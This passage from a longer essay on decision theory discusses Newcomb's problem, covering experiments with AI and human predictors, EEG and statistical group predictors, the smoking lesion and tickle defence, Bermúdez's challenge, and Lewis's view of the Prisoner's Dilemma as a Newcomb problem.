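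In the second study, Naito and Shirado asked people how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made if they played 100 times, starting fresh each time. The average answer was about 62 percent without the conversation and 63 percent with it. The prizes were so close in size that the break-even reliability was 66.7 percent. At 62 percent reliability, the expected value under EDT is $1.86 for taking one box and $2.14 for taking both, so a follower of EDT with average beliefs should have taken both.

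Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between one-boxers and two-boxers in how accurate they believed the AI was. Many people could have believed it was more than 67 percent accurate even if the average was lower, but if they accounted for most of the one-boxing, one-boxers should have reported clearly higher accuracy than two-boxers. Naito and Shirado conclude that some people treat their choice as evidence about the prediction and others, with similar beliefs about the AI, do not.

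But the question measured only part of what EDT uses. One-boxers estimated a, the AI's success rate with one-boxers, while two-boxers estimated b, its success rate with two-boxers. A one-boxer who answered 62 percent might also have thought that the AI would certainly have predicted two-boxing if they had taken both boxes. Then a + b − 1 would be 0.62, well over the required one third, and EDT would recommend taking one box. Another one-boxer who gave the same answer might have thought that the AI predicts one-boxing for 62 percent of people regardless of what they do, which makes a + b − 1 zero. Researchers would need to ask everyone about both choices to tell these beliefs apart.

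Nozick guessed that everyone would take both boxes at a reliability of 0.6, while Neal thought that many people would take only one. More than 40 percent of Naito and Shirado's participants took one box, at an average perceived reliability close to 0.6. Nozick's guess therefore seems to be wrong, even after allowing for people who would take one box with a random device in place of the predictor.

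A third study used imaginary situations. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer the participant a job by predicting whether he or she would go to interviews elsewhere. Across three such stories, the share of choices that corresponded to one-boxing was 10.6 percent with no predictor, 26.7 percent with an AI and 36.6 percent with a human expert. Participants may have thought the experts more accurate, but some of their comments suggest that they instead found a human predictor more acceptable. The stories gave no accuracy figures and put no values on the outcomes, so these rates cannot be compared with a break-even figure.

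The fourth study shows how the record of a predictor with no skill can improve. Participants played five rounds and saw each result. The AI always predicted one-boxing for about half of them and always predicted two-boxing for the rest. One-boxing stayed roughly level in the first group but fell to 30.6 percent by the last round in the second, as people found Box B empty. The AI's combined accuracy across the two groups therefore rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although neither version ever varied its prediction and a + b − 1 was zero for both. Participants' estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58 percent.

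Naito and Shirado stress that 30.6 percent is still twice the rate they found with a random generator, but that comparison group played only once. Someone who expects to play five rounds may take one box early on to try to get the AI to predict one-boxing later. This makes sense under CDT because earlier choices can cause later predictions. Neal excludes repeated play from his conditions for a Newcomb problem for this reason.

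| Experiment | What people heard about accuracy | Smaller and larger prize | Break-even reliability | Number of people | One-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | Right for 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers | 20 and 250 points | 0.54 | 40 | 65% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, first experiment | Two million predictions, no mistakes | $1,000 and $1 million, imaginary | 0.5005 | 99 | 84.8% |
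| The same, second experiment | Two million predictions, no mistakes | $1,000 and $1 million, imaginary | 0.5005 | 92 | 33.7% |
| Naito and Shirado, first study, AI group | Nothing | $1 and $3 | 0.667 | 100 | 41% |
| The same, second study, AI groups | Nothing | $1 and $3 | 0.667 | 301 | 42–45% |

None of these experiments gave different groups different accuracy figures while keeping everything else the same. Comparing rows can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the two rows with identical records and prizes differ by 51 percentage points. A cleaner experiment could keep Shafir and Tversky's prizes and tell separate groups that the program was right 50, 60, 75 or 95 percent of the time for each choice. If everyone followed EDT and believed the stated figure, nobody in the 50 percent group would take one box, and everybody in the other groups would. If everyone followed CDT, nobody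 in any group would take one box. A gradual rise would suggest that people discount the stated figure by different amounts, or that they find both arguments persuasive and give more weight to the evidence as it gets stronger.

### Guessing the next key

The predictors in these experiments were made up, but a program that guesses which of two keys a person will press next makes real predictions and is easy to build. The program can keep a tally of which key the person pressed after each of the eight possible three-key sequences. It then guesses the key with the higher tally for the three keys just pressed. If the person presses keys at random, the program will be right 50 percent of the time on average. If a person trying to look random switches keys 60 percent of the time, guessing a switch every time will be right 60 percent of the time, and the tallies will lead the program to guess this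 way.

If the keys stood for one box and two boxes, 60 percent accuracy would be well above the break-even reliability for the standard prizes, exactly at it if the larger prize were five times the smaller, and below it for Naito and Shirado's prizes.

The program still can't be used as a Newcomb predictor in any simple way. It has no tallies when the person presses the first key, so it needs a long series of choices by the same person. With money at stake, a follower of CDT would have a reason to press "one box" for most of the series, so that the program predicts it, and "two boxes" at the end. For a player who knew the counting rule and remembered the earlier keys, the choice would give no further evidence about the program's guess, so EDT would also recommend two boxes.

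A person can also base a choice on something unrelated to earlier choices. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a chooser who remembers a summer camp, a counsellor there and a candy bar, counts the letters in their names, and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. A tally of past key presses does not record that memory. Aaronson concludes that a predictor who could cope with any such method would have to know nearly everything about the person. But a predictor needs to cope with every such method only if it must be right nearly always. If one chooser in ten counted letters, and the predictor was right about half of those and 60 percent of the rest, it would still be right 59 percent of the time.

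### Reading the choice from the brain

A predictor might do better by recording brain activity, since the activity that leads to a choice must begin before the person acts. Maoz and colleagues (2019) review studies that found traces of a decision hundreds of milliseconds, and sometimes seconds, before people reported having consciously decided. This research began with an experiment by Benjamin Libet and colleagues in 1983. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to study the readiness potential, a gradual build-up of negative voltage before a person moves.

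A long lead time does not imply an accurate prediction. The readiness potential precedes a voluntary movement, but a signal that somebody is about to reach out does not indicate whether they will take one box or two. A predictor that could time every choice to the millisecond, but could not tell which choice was coming, would have a reliability of 0.5. It needs a signal that differs between the two choices, although with the standard prizes the difference can be tiny. If a recording allowed it to be right 60 percent of the time, roughly 100 predictions would be enough for statistical significance. Libet's participants were also making spontaneous movements with nothing at stake. The signal before such a movement may be absent, or may mean something else, when a person is weighing arguments about a million dollars.

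The philosopher Peter Slezak has proposed using such signals to build a Newcomb predictor, an experiment he calls "easily realizable" in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013). As Neal explains it, an EEG can detect a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person becomes aware of it, so a machine could fill the box in that interval. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice. He makes a similar complaint about a scenario by the physicist J. H. Schmidt, which gives the chooser one minute. Neal says that if Schmidt's argument depended on that limit, Schmidt's paper would refute itself, because it clearly took more than a minute to write.

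Suppose someone sits in front of the boxes for ten minutes with electrodes attached, and the machine fills the opaque box as soon as it detects a decision. For nearly all of that time the box has not been filled, and the person's thoughts can still affect what goes into it. A follower of CDT who understands the machine will therefore decide to take one box, because that decision causes the machine to put the money in. CDT's calculation is then the same as EDT's, and so is the break-even reliability. The two theories disagree only once the chooser can no longer influence the box, and the 400 milliseconds left by then are too short to reconsider.

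Slezak might see the short interval as an advantage. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), he argued that the only relevant brain state is the one at the moment of decision. If a predictor relies on an earlier state, the person can still depart from it, and Slezak thinks a reliable predictor would have foreseen the departure. He believes the puzzle is a disguised paradox of self-reference with no right answer. But his argument requires too much of the predictor. In his own statement of the problem, the predictor is right 95 percent of the time, so one person in twenty can depart from the prediction without contradicting the setup. EDT and CDT would still disagree if far more people departed from it.

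A machine could instead read the decision early and leave plenty of time for second thoughts. Let R be its reliability in detecting a person's first decision, and let s be the probability that the person later reverses it, assumed equal for both choices and unrelated to the machine's errors. The machine's reliability about the final choice, R′, is then

R′ = R(1 − s) + (1 − R)s

which is the same as

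2R′ − 1 = (2R − 1)(1 − 2s)

If R is 0.8 and a quarter of people change their minds, R′ is 0.65. Accuracy falls to chance only if half of them do. So a machine of this kind could give people ten minutes to think and its accuracy could still stay above the break-even figure for the standard prizes.

But people usually remember what they first decided when they face the slow machine. That memory screens off the correlation between the final choice and the prediction, just as a remembered answer does with a predictor that interviews people, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes for the extra thousand. The theories also agree about the quick machine, where both recommend taking one box. With a slow machine, they would disagree only if it detected something that the person doesn't know and that predicts the final choice better than the first decision does.

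## A predictor that sorts people into groups

A predictor could beat chance by keeping statistics on how different kinds of people choose, without reading anyone's brain. Neal thinks it would be a coincidence if philosophy students took one box at the same rate as the rest of the population, since the two groups probably also go to the cinema at different rates. He uses such differences to design a Newcomb problem without aliens or future technology, and he hopes people can judge it by common sense.

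His conditions rule out a predictor that sees the future. The pool of participants must include both one-boxers and two-boxers, and some of them must be inclined to think carefully, since the philosophical problem is about what to choose after deliberating. The two conditions on accuracy are more demanding. The predictor must have the same reliability R for both choices, and nothing a participant knows should change that figure in his or her own case.

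### How the predictor sets its odds

Suppose the predictor divides the population into groups. For each group, w is the group's share of the population, q is the share of its members who take one box, and p is the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing for a member. The predictor has to measure w and q, but it chooses p. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, the predictor randomizes its prediction for each member.

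It will be equally reliable for both choices if

Σ wqp / Σ wq = R

Σ w(1 − q)(1 − p) / Σ w(1 − q) = R

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. In the first equation, the bottom of the fraction is the share of the population who take one box, and the top is the share who take one box and were expected to. The second equation does the same for two-boxers.

In Neal's example, one group contains 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members take one box. The other contains 20 percent, and 55 percent of its members take one box. Out of 1,000 people, that makes:

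| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Small group (200 people) | 110 | 90 |
| Everyone | 150 | 850 |

The obvious method is to predict whatever most members of a group do. The predictor then predicts two-boxing for everyone in the large group and one-boxing for everyone in the small one. It correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3 percent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4 percent). To equalize these rates, it has to predict one-boxing for some members of the large group. If it does so for a random 13.9 percent of them, it gets five or six more one-boxers right and about 105 more two-boxers wrong. Its reliability is then 0.770 for both choices, the highest equal rate possible with these two groups.

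Evening out the rates makes the predictor worse by the measure that matters to EDT, a + b − 1, which falls from 0.627 to 0.541. Neal asks for equal rates mainly for simplicity, and they can lead to odd predictions. Suppose a small group makes up a tenth of the population, 40 percent of its members take one box, and everyone outside it takes both. The predictor then achieves its best equal reliability, 0.941, by predicting one-boxing for 94 percent of the group, although most of its members take both boxes.

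Two groups will rarely be enough for good predictions, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of traits used to define them. Twenty yes-or-no traits define more than a million groups, and the predictor would have to watch hundreds of millions of people to measure q in each. Neal suggests a statistical model in which traits interact only in pairs, which needs 231 parameters. The predictor could use the model to sort people into about ten bands, from least to most likely to take one box, and then measure the true rate in each band with a new sample. The measured rates would be valid even if the model was badly wrong.

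People's choices may also depend on how accurate they believe the predictor is, which creates a circularity. People who hear that R is 0.7 might behave in a way that allows a reliability of only 0.65, people who hear 0.65 might allow only 0.6, and so on down to chance. Neal admits that this could happen but thinks it unlikely, because although a lower stated accuracy may make more people take both boxes, it gives them little reason to become harder to predict. That seems right, though nobody has run the experiment.

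### Whether the figure applies to the chooser

Suppose a participant in Neal's example knows that she belongs to the small group and that the predictor expects everyone in it to take one box. She can then be certain that the million is there. The prediction is sure to be correct if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both, so a + b − 1 is zero for her, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. Similarly, for a member of the large group who knows its p, the million is there with probability 0.139 whatever he does.

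A participant who doesn't know her group should reason differently. She might well not know it if the predictor sorts people by brain volume or by a gene. Before she chooses, she has a 20 percent chance of being in the small group. If she takes one box, that rises to 110 in 150, or 73 percent, and the probability of the million is

0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

If she takes both, the chance that she is in the small group falls to 90 in 850, and the probability of an empty box is also 0.770. EDT then recommends one-boxing, with an expected payoff of about $770,000, against $231,000 for taking both. Neal shows that the result holds for any values of w, q and p that satisfy the two equations, so a participant who also doesn't know those values should still expect a reliability of R.

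The same person can perceive a reliability of 0.770, or be so certain of the contents that her choice gives her no further evidence about them, depending on which group she compares herself with. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Everybody belongs to many groups with different frequencies. A narrower group resembles the person more closely but offers fewer cases to count, and the narrowest contains only that person. The philosopher Ellery Eells, whom Neal cites, distinguished Type-A beliefs, about a randomly selected participant, from Type-B beliefs, about the particular person who is deciding, and only Type-B beliefs should guide a decision.

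Neal gives the participant a probability distribution over the groups' unknown one-boxing rates, which she updates on her own choice, rather than trying to pick out a single correct group. If she knows her group but not its rate q, her taking one box is like a sample of one from that group. She then thinks one-boxing is more common among people like her, and therefore that the predictor was more likely to expect it. If the groups are the same size and she has the same expectations about each, she learns nothing useful from knowing which one she is in, and her perceived reliability is exactly R.

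The figures change when she can tell the groups apart. These are some of Neal's results for two groups and a predictor with an R of 0.7:

| What the participant knows about herself | Probability of a correct prediction if she takes one box | The same if she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| She is in one of two equal groups | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Her group has 60% of the population | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Her group has 40% | 0.660 | 0.660 |
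| Her group has 20% | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| The groups are equal, but she has a trait, unknown to the predictor, that only 20% of people share | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Her group has 20%, and she expects one-boxing to be uncommon, especially in the larger group | 0.769 | 0.287 |

The surprising result in the last row comes from what the participant believes about the two groups. With an R of 0.7, the predictor must predict one-boxing for at least 70 percent of one group and at most 30 percent of the other. The participant believes that the larger group mostly takes both boxes, so she infers that the predictor probably predicts one-boxing for most of her own, smaller group. She is therefore fairly confident that the million is in the box before she chooses, and if she took both boxes, the predictor would probably have been wrong about her.

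This case falls far short of Neal's condition, but EDT still recommends taking one box. The two probabilities add up to 1.056, so a + b − 1 is 0.056, which is 56 times the 0.001 that EDT requires. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $769,000, compared with $714,000 for two-boxing. Neal's condition is therefore much stricter than necessary for EDT and CDT to conflict, at least with the standard prizes. If the larger prize were only ten times the smaller one, the required difference would be 0.1, and this participant should take both boxes under either theory.

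Neal considers participants' private knowledge the biggest threat to his design. A participant may have had an unusual religious upbringing, or may think of an ingenious argument for two-boxing while deliberating and doubt that any statistics could have accounted for it. He suggests that the predictor could keep its groups secret, or use groups so narrow that the unusual trait is common within them. It also helps if participants don't know how common their traits are. In the examples where Neal assumes this, the perceived reliability stays between about 0.64 and 0.74. But those examples include only one private trait, and a real participant knows thousands of things about herself.

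The condition can fail simply because a participant knows her own plan. Suppose half of all participants use a random device to take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do the same with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, and predicts the more likely choice for each, will be right 80 percent of the time among both one-boxers and two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor expected her to take one box, and she learns nothing more about the box's contents from the device's result.

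Neal finds the same flaw in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), who favour one-boxing. In their imaginary game show, an oracle, Cassandra, is right 99 percent of the time. A single parent takes one box and wins the million. The next contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only about her studies. Her classmates scoff at the parent's choice. The student takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and mutters that it was good she took both because otherwise she would have had nothing.

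Neal thinks the student chose correctly, although the story seems to make fun of two-boxers. She knew that Cassandra had only one fact to go on, and she had learned from her classmates' reaction what philosophy students do. She could work out before choosing that the box was empty, so taking the thousand was also the right choice under EDT. Neal tries to repair the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who has just started the course and hasn't heard what other students think. Her choice would then be some evidence about theirs. But she might also decide that intelligence officers are unusual among philosophy students, and that Cassandra's 99 percent is weak evidence about her.

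### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Nozick's baseball player faced a correlation that involved no predictor. The best-known case of this kind is the smoking lesion, which *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this imaginary world, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than non-smokers, even though smoking doesn't cause it. Someone who would enjoy smoking, but would much rather avoid cancer, has to decide whether to smoke.

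Almost everyone thinks this person should smoke, and CDT recommends it because smoking is more enjoyable whether or not the person has the lesion. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, since smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. FDT recommends smoking here and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Defenders of EDT usually answer with the *tickle defence*. It holds that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and that a person can notice the craving before deciding. Here is an invented population of 1,000 people:

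| | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People with the craving | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| People without it | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Everyone | 330 of 500 (66%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |

Smoking is a sign of cancer in the population as a whole, but not among people with the craving or among people without it, because smokers and non-smokers within each group have the same risk. The craving screens off the correlation between smoking and cancer. A person who feels the craving already knows that their risk is high, and abstaining wouldn't be evidence that it is lower. In Eells's terms, the decision maker should use the row for their own group rather than the bottom row, which describes a random person. EDT then recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it.

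Eells extended the idea from a single craving to everything a person believes and wants. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the derivation. Let A be the act, C the common cause, S the outcome, and T a full description of the person's beliefs and desires. If C can influence the act only through T, then

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Someone who already knows T learns nothing about the act by learning about the lesion. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so the act tells that person nothing about the lesion either:

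P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A)

If the act is connected to cancer only through the lesion, it follows that

P(S | T and A) = P(S | T)

The last step assumes that the common cause is a *conjunctive fork*, meaning that its effects are uncorrelated once the cause is known. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended EDT without that assumption, relying instead on assumptions about rational deliberation that they considered weak.

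Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, reached a similar result without mentioning common causes. He argued that people should judge an act by the beliefs they expect to have once they have decided, and should choose only an act that still looks best then. This test requires them to imagine deciding on one act and then carrying out another. Suppose a participant facing a predictor with a reliability of 0.77 decides to take one box. She now expects to find the million with probability 0.77, but taking the second box too would bring her another $1,000, so her decision fails the test. If she decides to take both, she expects the million with probability 0.23, and taking both is still $1,000 better than taking one, so that decision passes.

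According to Slezak, Jeffrey later stopped accepting Newcomb problems as genuine decision problems and compared them to Escher's staircase, which looks possible at every step but can't exist.

### Objections to the defence

Neal suspects that the tickle defence is too clever. People agree almost at once that the person should smoke, and he doubts that they decide this by considering cravings. They may just notice that smoking does no harm, which is CDT's reason, and defenders of EDT may have come up with the craving explanation afterwards. This is a fair guess about psychology, but a theory can give the right advice for a reason that most people never think of.

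A more serious worry is that the derivation assumes people can describe all their relevant beliefs and desires, and few can. Khan discusses a repair by the philosopher Simon Huttegger, in which the person gains this knowledge gradually while deliberating. In Huttegger's version, a person who follows EDT ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Khan finds that Huttegger's method of bringing EDT into agreement with CDT doesn't work in every problem. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which city a woman will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. As soon as she leans towards staying in Damascus, fleeing to Aleppo looks safer, and as soon as she leans towards fleeing, staying looks safer. If fleeing also has a small drawback, a sophisticated version of CDT recommends fleeing with a probability slightly below one half. Whether Huttegger's method can bring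 EDT to the same answer depends on exactly how her self-knowledge develops as she deliberates, which doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem. Khan thinks that full agreement would require questionable assumptions.

Another objection is that the lesion might affect which decision theory someone follows. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) gives a key idea of the defence, that a rational person's choices depend only on beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and that the person knows this. Neal imagines a world where everybody wants to smoke and knows that the correlation isn't causal. Interviews show no difference between the beliefs or desires of smokers and non-smokers. The lesion must then work by making people more likely to reason as CDT recommends, so people can't tell from a craving, before they decide, whether they have the lesion.

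Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, because a realistic one would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation, and EDT and CDT give those people the same advice. Eells thought that the common cause couldn't change a rational person's decision rule. Neal replies to Ahmed that a story can stipulate that everybody has heard of the correlation. He replies to Eells that intelligent people have disagreed about decision theory for decades, so many of them must be following the wrong rule, however rational they try to be.

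Neal admits that his story is far-fetched, but it is hardly more so than the original lesion. It shows that the tickle defence can't cover every correlation produced by a common cause. This matters for the group predictor because Neal's conditions give all participants the same desire for money and the same beliefs about the set-up. If some groups take one box more often than others, the groups must differ in how their members reason, and a participant can't tell which group she is in by noticing that she wants a million dollars.

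### Do one-boxers leave richer?

One-boxers often put their argument from riches as a question: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With a group predictor, it is possible to see where the riches come from. These are the average winnings in Neal's example when the reliability is 0.770:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Small group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Large group | $138,500 | $139,500 |
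| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers do better overall because most of them are in the group whose box the predictor always fills. Similarly, non-smokers in the lesion example get cancer less often than smokers, but few people think this gives someone with the craving a reason to abstain.

Neal makes the point even more starkly with an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for the whole population. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population take one box, and leaves every box empty if most take both. Participants know that the majority is, say, 80 percent, but not which way it goes. A participant who starts with no opinion and thinks of herself as typical should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. If she takes one box, the probability of the million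 is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she takes both, it is 0.2, so EDT recommends one-boxing. It does so only because the participant doesn't know which prediction the predictor made. This predictor is no better at telling people apart than a stranger who predicts two-boxing for everyone.

In the impersonal problem, either every participant finds a million or none does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Nobody can therefore object to two-boxing by asking why two-boxers aren't rich. A one-boxer expects to be rich and a two-boxer expects to be poor, but only because each takes their own choice as a sign of what the majority did.

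A follower of EDT can accept all these figures and still take one box. The participant doesn't know her group, so she can't use its row in the table, and given what she does know, one-boxers receive $770,000 on average. Neal replies that she would take both boxes whether she learned that she was in the small group or the large one, so she should take both without knowing. The philosopher John Pollock used the same reasoning about a predictor that relies on a gene. He concluded that nobody should pay $500 for a genetic test before choosing, since the result wouldn't change the choice.

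Ahmed rejects this step. Before the test, the choice is evidence of what is in the box, but afterwards it isn't, so Ahmed thinks the person faces two different problems and can rationally choose differently in each. He says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT.

Neal thinks that paying for such a test would be clearly irrational, and that EDT seems to recommend it in his version of the smoking lesion. With a group predictor, whether EDT recommends paying depends on who would pay. Suppose a participant can pay $500 to learn her group, and will then take both boxes. If only people inclined to one-box would pay, then paying is as good a sign of the million as one-boxing is, and its expected value is $770,500, which is $500 more than taking one box without the test. If all kinds of people are equally likely to pay, the expected value is only about $311,000, so a follower of EDT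 should refuse the test and take one box.

In both cases, the advice depends on which group the participant would seem to belong to, although nothing she does can change her group. This seems a good reason to side with Neal about the group predictor. The table of winnings weakens the argument that one-boxing is right because one-boxers end up richer, since their whole advantage comes from how many of them are in each group. It doesn't refute EDT, because EDT's followers can consistently insist that only the bottom row is available to them.

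Two-boxers can also agree that it is profitable to be the sort of person who takes one box. The LessWrong post *Why one-box?* distinguishes the best kind of agent to be from the best decision to make. Someone who could change how the predictor will classify her has a causal reason to do so, but only until it fills the box.

Neal thinks people miss this because the causal connections in a realistic case are so complicated. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, with a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time. It might use church membership, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores. Reading *The Divine Comedy* might make people more or less likely to take one box. The participant can't list all the possibilities, but Neal argues that two-boxing is better in each of them, just as smoking is better with or without the lesion. He attributes the temptation to one-box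 to the quasi-magical thinking that Shafir and Tversky described. That may explain why some people one-box, but it can't show that they are wrong, and it doesn't fit somebody like Ahmed, who has worked through the causal connections and rejects the inference. Neal also limits his advice to predictors of this kind, and would take one box if the predictor simulated his thoughts.

### Bermúdez's challenge

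The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez denies that anyone has found a real Newcomb problem. He challenged those who disagree to describe one in full and to explain convincingly how a rational person could have the conditional probabilities it requires. Neal presents the group predictor as an answer to this challenge.

Bermúdez accepts that people face choices that look like Newcomb's. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow gives the example of a Calvinist who believes that resisting temptation is a sign of being predestined for heaven, although the matter was settled long ago. But Bermúdez counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. He argues that in realistic cases a person can gather all the readily available evidence about the prediction before acting. The act then provides no further evidence about it, and both theories recommend the same choice.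 Gallow points out that this argument is closely related to the tickle defence. An undated talk abstract, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, makes the weaker claim that realistic cases of disagreement are rare, and suggests that people can often avoid them by changing some other part of the problem.

Neal answers the first half of the challenge well. He describes a mechanism that uses only ordinary statistics and shows how it could be equally reliable for one-boxers and two-boxers. He also derives the conditional probabilities rather than assuming them. A participant who doesn't know her group has not overlooked any readily available evidence if the groups depend on a gene she can't test or on categories the predictor keeps secret.

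The second half is harder, because the person has to be rational and to know a good deal about herself. Suppose a participant has been a convinced two-boxer for years. She already knows how people who think as she does will choose, and has adjusted her estimate of what is in the box accordingly. She learns almost nothing new when she takes both boxes, and if her hand slipped and she took only one, that would hardly be evidence that the predictor had expected it. Her settled conviction plays the same role as the craving in the smoking case. Eells argued more generally that the act is independent of the prediction for rational participants who know their beliefs and desires. Neal replies that this holds only if all participants are perfectly rational, in which case they would all choose alike and the predictor's task would be trivial.

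That reply works for participants who haven't yet made up their minds, because their final choice can still be evidence of how people like them reason. It works less well for someone with a settled rule. But with the standard prizes, Neal only needs the choice to change the probability of the million by more than a thousandth, which could easily happen if a participant is even slightly unsure how she will finally decide. If the larger prize were only twice the smaller one, the required difference would be one half, and a settled conviction would probably be enough to make the theories agree.

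Gallow reports a different response from the philosopher Reuben Stern, who thinks that people bound by the norms of practical rationality should, to that extent, regard themselves as unpredictable, however well the predictor does with everyone else. This puts the chooser in a reference class of exceptions. Gallow answers that predictability matters only to followers of EDT, since CDT recommends two-boxing either way, so it can't be what the two theories disagree about. As a claim about accuracy, Stern's suggestion is also hard to believe of a group predictor, because its record already includes many people who deliberated carefully and thought they were exceptions.

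Neal doesn't claim that anyone will carry out his design, which would be expensive and would require deceiving a large number of people. He says it is an empirical question whether real participants would think the stated accuracy applied to them. His argument requires only a case that people can easily imagine happening, and the group predictor provides one, at least for participants who are still undecided when they sit down in front of the boxes.

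## Opponents who predict you: a fellow prisoner, a driver and a seller

A group predictor studies how similar people choose and fills the box accordingly. In some ordinary games, another person's choice sets the payoffs directly, so no predictor is needed. A player can still treat their own choice as a sign of what the other person will do.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the best known of these games is Newcomb's problem in a different setting. In his version, two prisoners sit in separate rooms, and each can take $1,000 from a transparent box or leave it there. A prisoner who leaves the thousand gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner then receives $1,000,000. Each of them faces these winnings:

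| | The other prisoner leaves the thousand | The other prisoner takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand (cooperate) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the thousand (defect) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The four sums are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with cooperating in place of one-boxing and defecting in place of two-boxing. The other prisoner isn't trying to predict anything, but Lewis replies that this doesn't matter. A prediction could come during or after the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to believe the prediction, because a machine could pay out the million according to the result of some process that tends to match the choice. The best such process would be to build a replica of the chooser, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

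The other prisoner is probably a poor replica, but Lewis requires only a slight resemblance. He averages the probability that the prisoners will match if the chooser defects and the probability that they will match if the chooser cooperates. EDT recommends cooperating when this average exceeds (1 + K/M)/2, or 0.5005 with these sums. This is equivalent to the earlier condition that a + b − 1 must exceed K/M. Lewis himself would defect however alike the prisoners were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes.

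Bermúdez objects that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma by definition knows nothing about the other's choice, whereas a Newcomb chooser has a good idea of the prediction after choosing. Neal calls this a dispute about terminology, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also sides with Lewis. Whatever their problem is called, two people in Lewis's cells would still have to decide what to do, and EDT and CDT could still imply different choices.

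### Smaller prizes need better replicas

The threshold is low only because Lewis chose such unequal prizes. Let t be the payoff for defecting against someone who cooperates, w the payoff when both cooperate, p the payoff when both defect, and s the payoff for cooperating against someone who defects. If the two choices match with probability m, whichever choice the player makes, then cooperating is worth wm + s(1 − m) and defecting is worth pm + t(1 − m). EDT recommends cooperating when

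m > (t − s) / ((t − s) + (w − p))

Textbooks often use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which put the threshold at 5/7, or about 0.71. A cooperator gets 2 points more than a defector if the choices match (3 against 1), but 5 points less if they don't (0 against 5). Matches therefore have to be two and a half times as likely as mismatches for cooperating to do as well as defecting on average.

Lewis's shortcut of averaging the two probabilities also fails with these payoffs. It works in his game because defecting gains $1,000 whatever the other prisoner does. In the textbook game, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but 1 point against a defector. EDT therefore recommends cooperating only if 3a + 4b > 5, where a is the chance that the other prisoner cooperates if you do, and b is the chance that the other prisoner defects if you do. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, EDT recommends cooperating.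 If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but EDT recommends defecting.

### Your own choice as a sample of one

Most players have no record of how often people like them choose alike, but they do know their own choice. A player with a uniform prior over the share of cooperators in the population can apply the rule of succession to that single observation. The player should then think there is a 2/3 chance that the other person makes the same choice, whether that is to cooperate or to defect, so m is 2/3.

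With Lewis's prizes, this is more than enough for EDT to recommend cooperating, which has an expected payoff of about $667,000, compared with about $334,000 for defecting. It falls just short with the textbook payoffs, where cooperating is worth 2 points and defecting 2.33, so EDT and CDT both recommend defecting.

That result depends on the prior. Statisticians often represent ignorance with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), instead, which gives more weight to the possibility that nearly everyone chooses alike. With this prior, m is 0.75 after one observation. Cooperating is then worth 2.25 points and defecting 2, so EDT recommends cooperating. Two standard priors for representing ignorance about other people therefore lead to opposite recommendations, and it is hard to see how a player could justify relying on one rather than the other.

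The more a player knows about other people, the less his or her own choice adds. Neal works this out for a player whose knowledge is equivalent to having watched a number of people in the same situation, half of whom cooperated. If that number is n, the chance of a match is

(n/2 + 1) / (n + 1)

The uniform prior corresponds to an n of 2. With an n of 10, m is 0.545, well below what the textbook payoffs require, but with Lewis's prizes EDT recommends cooperation until n reaches about 1,000. A player who knew the exact share of cooperators, and thought that people decide independently given that share, would learn nothing about the other player from his or her own choice. So a follower of EDT might cooperate, then read a large survey of how people play the game, and defect the next time. Followers of EDT can accept this, since the survey changes what the choice is evidence of, but the cooperation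 they recommend between strangers depends on the strangers knowing little about people in general.

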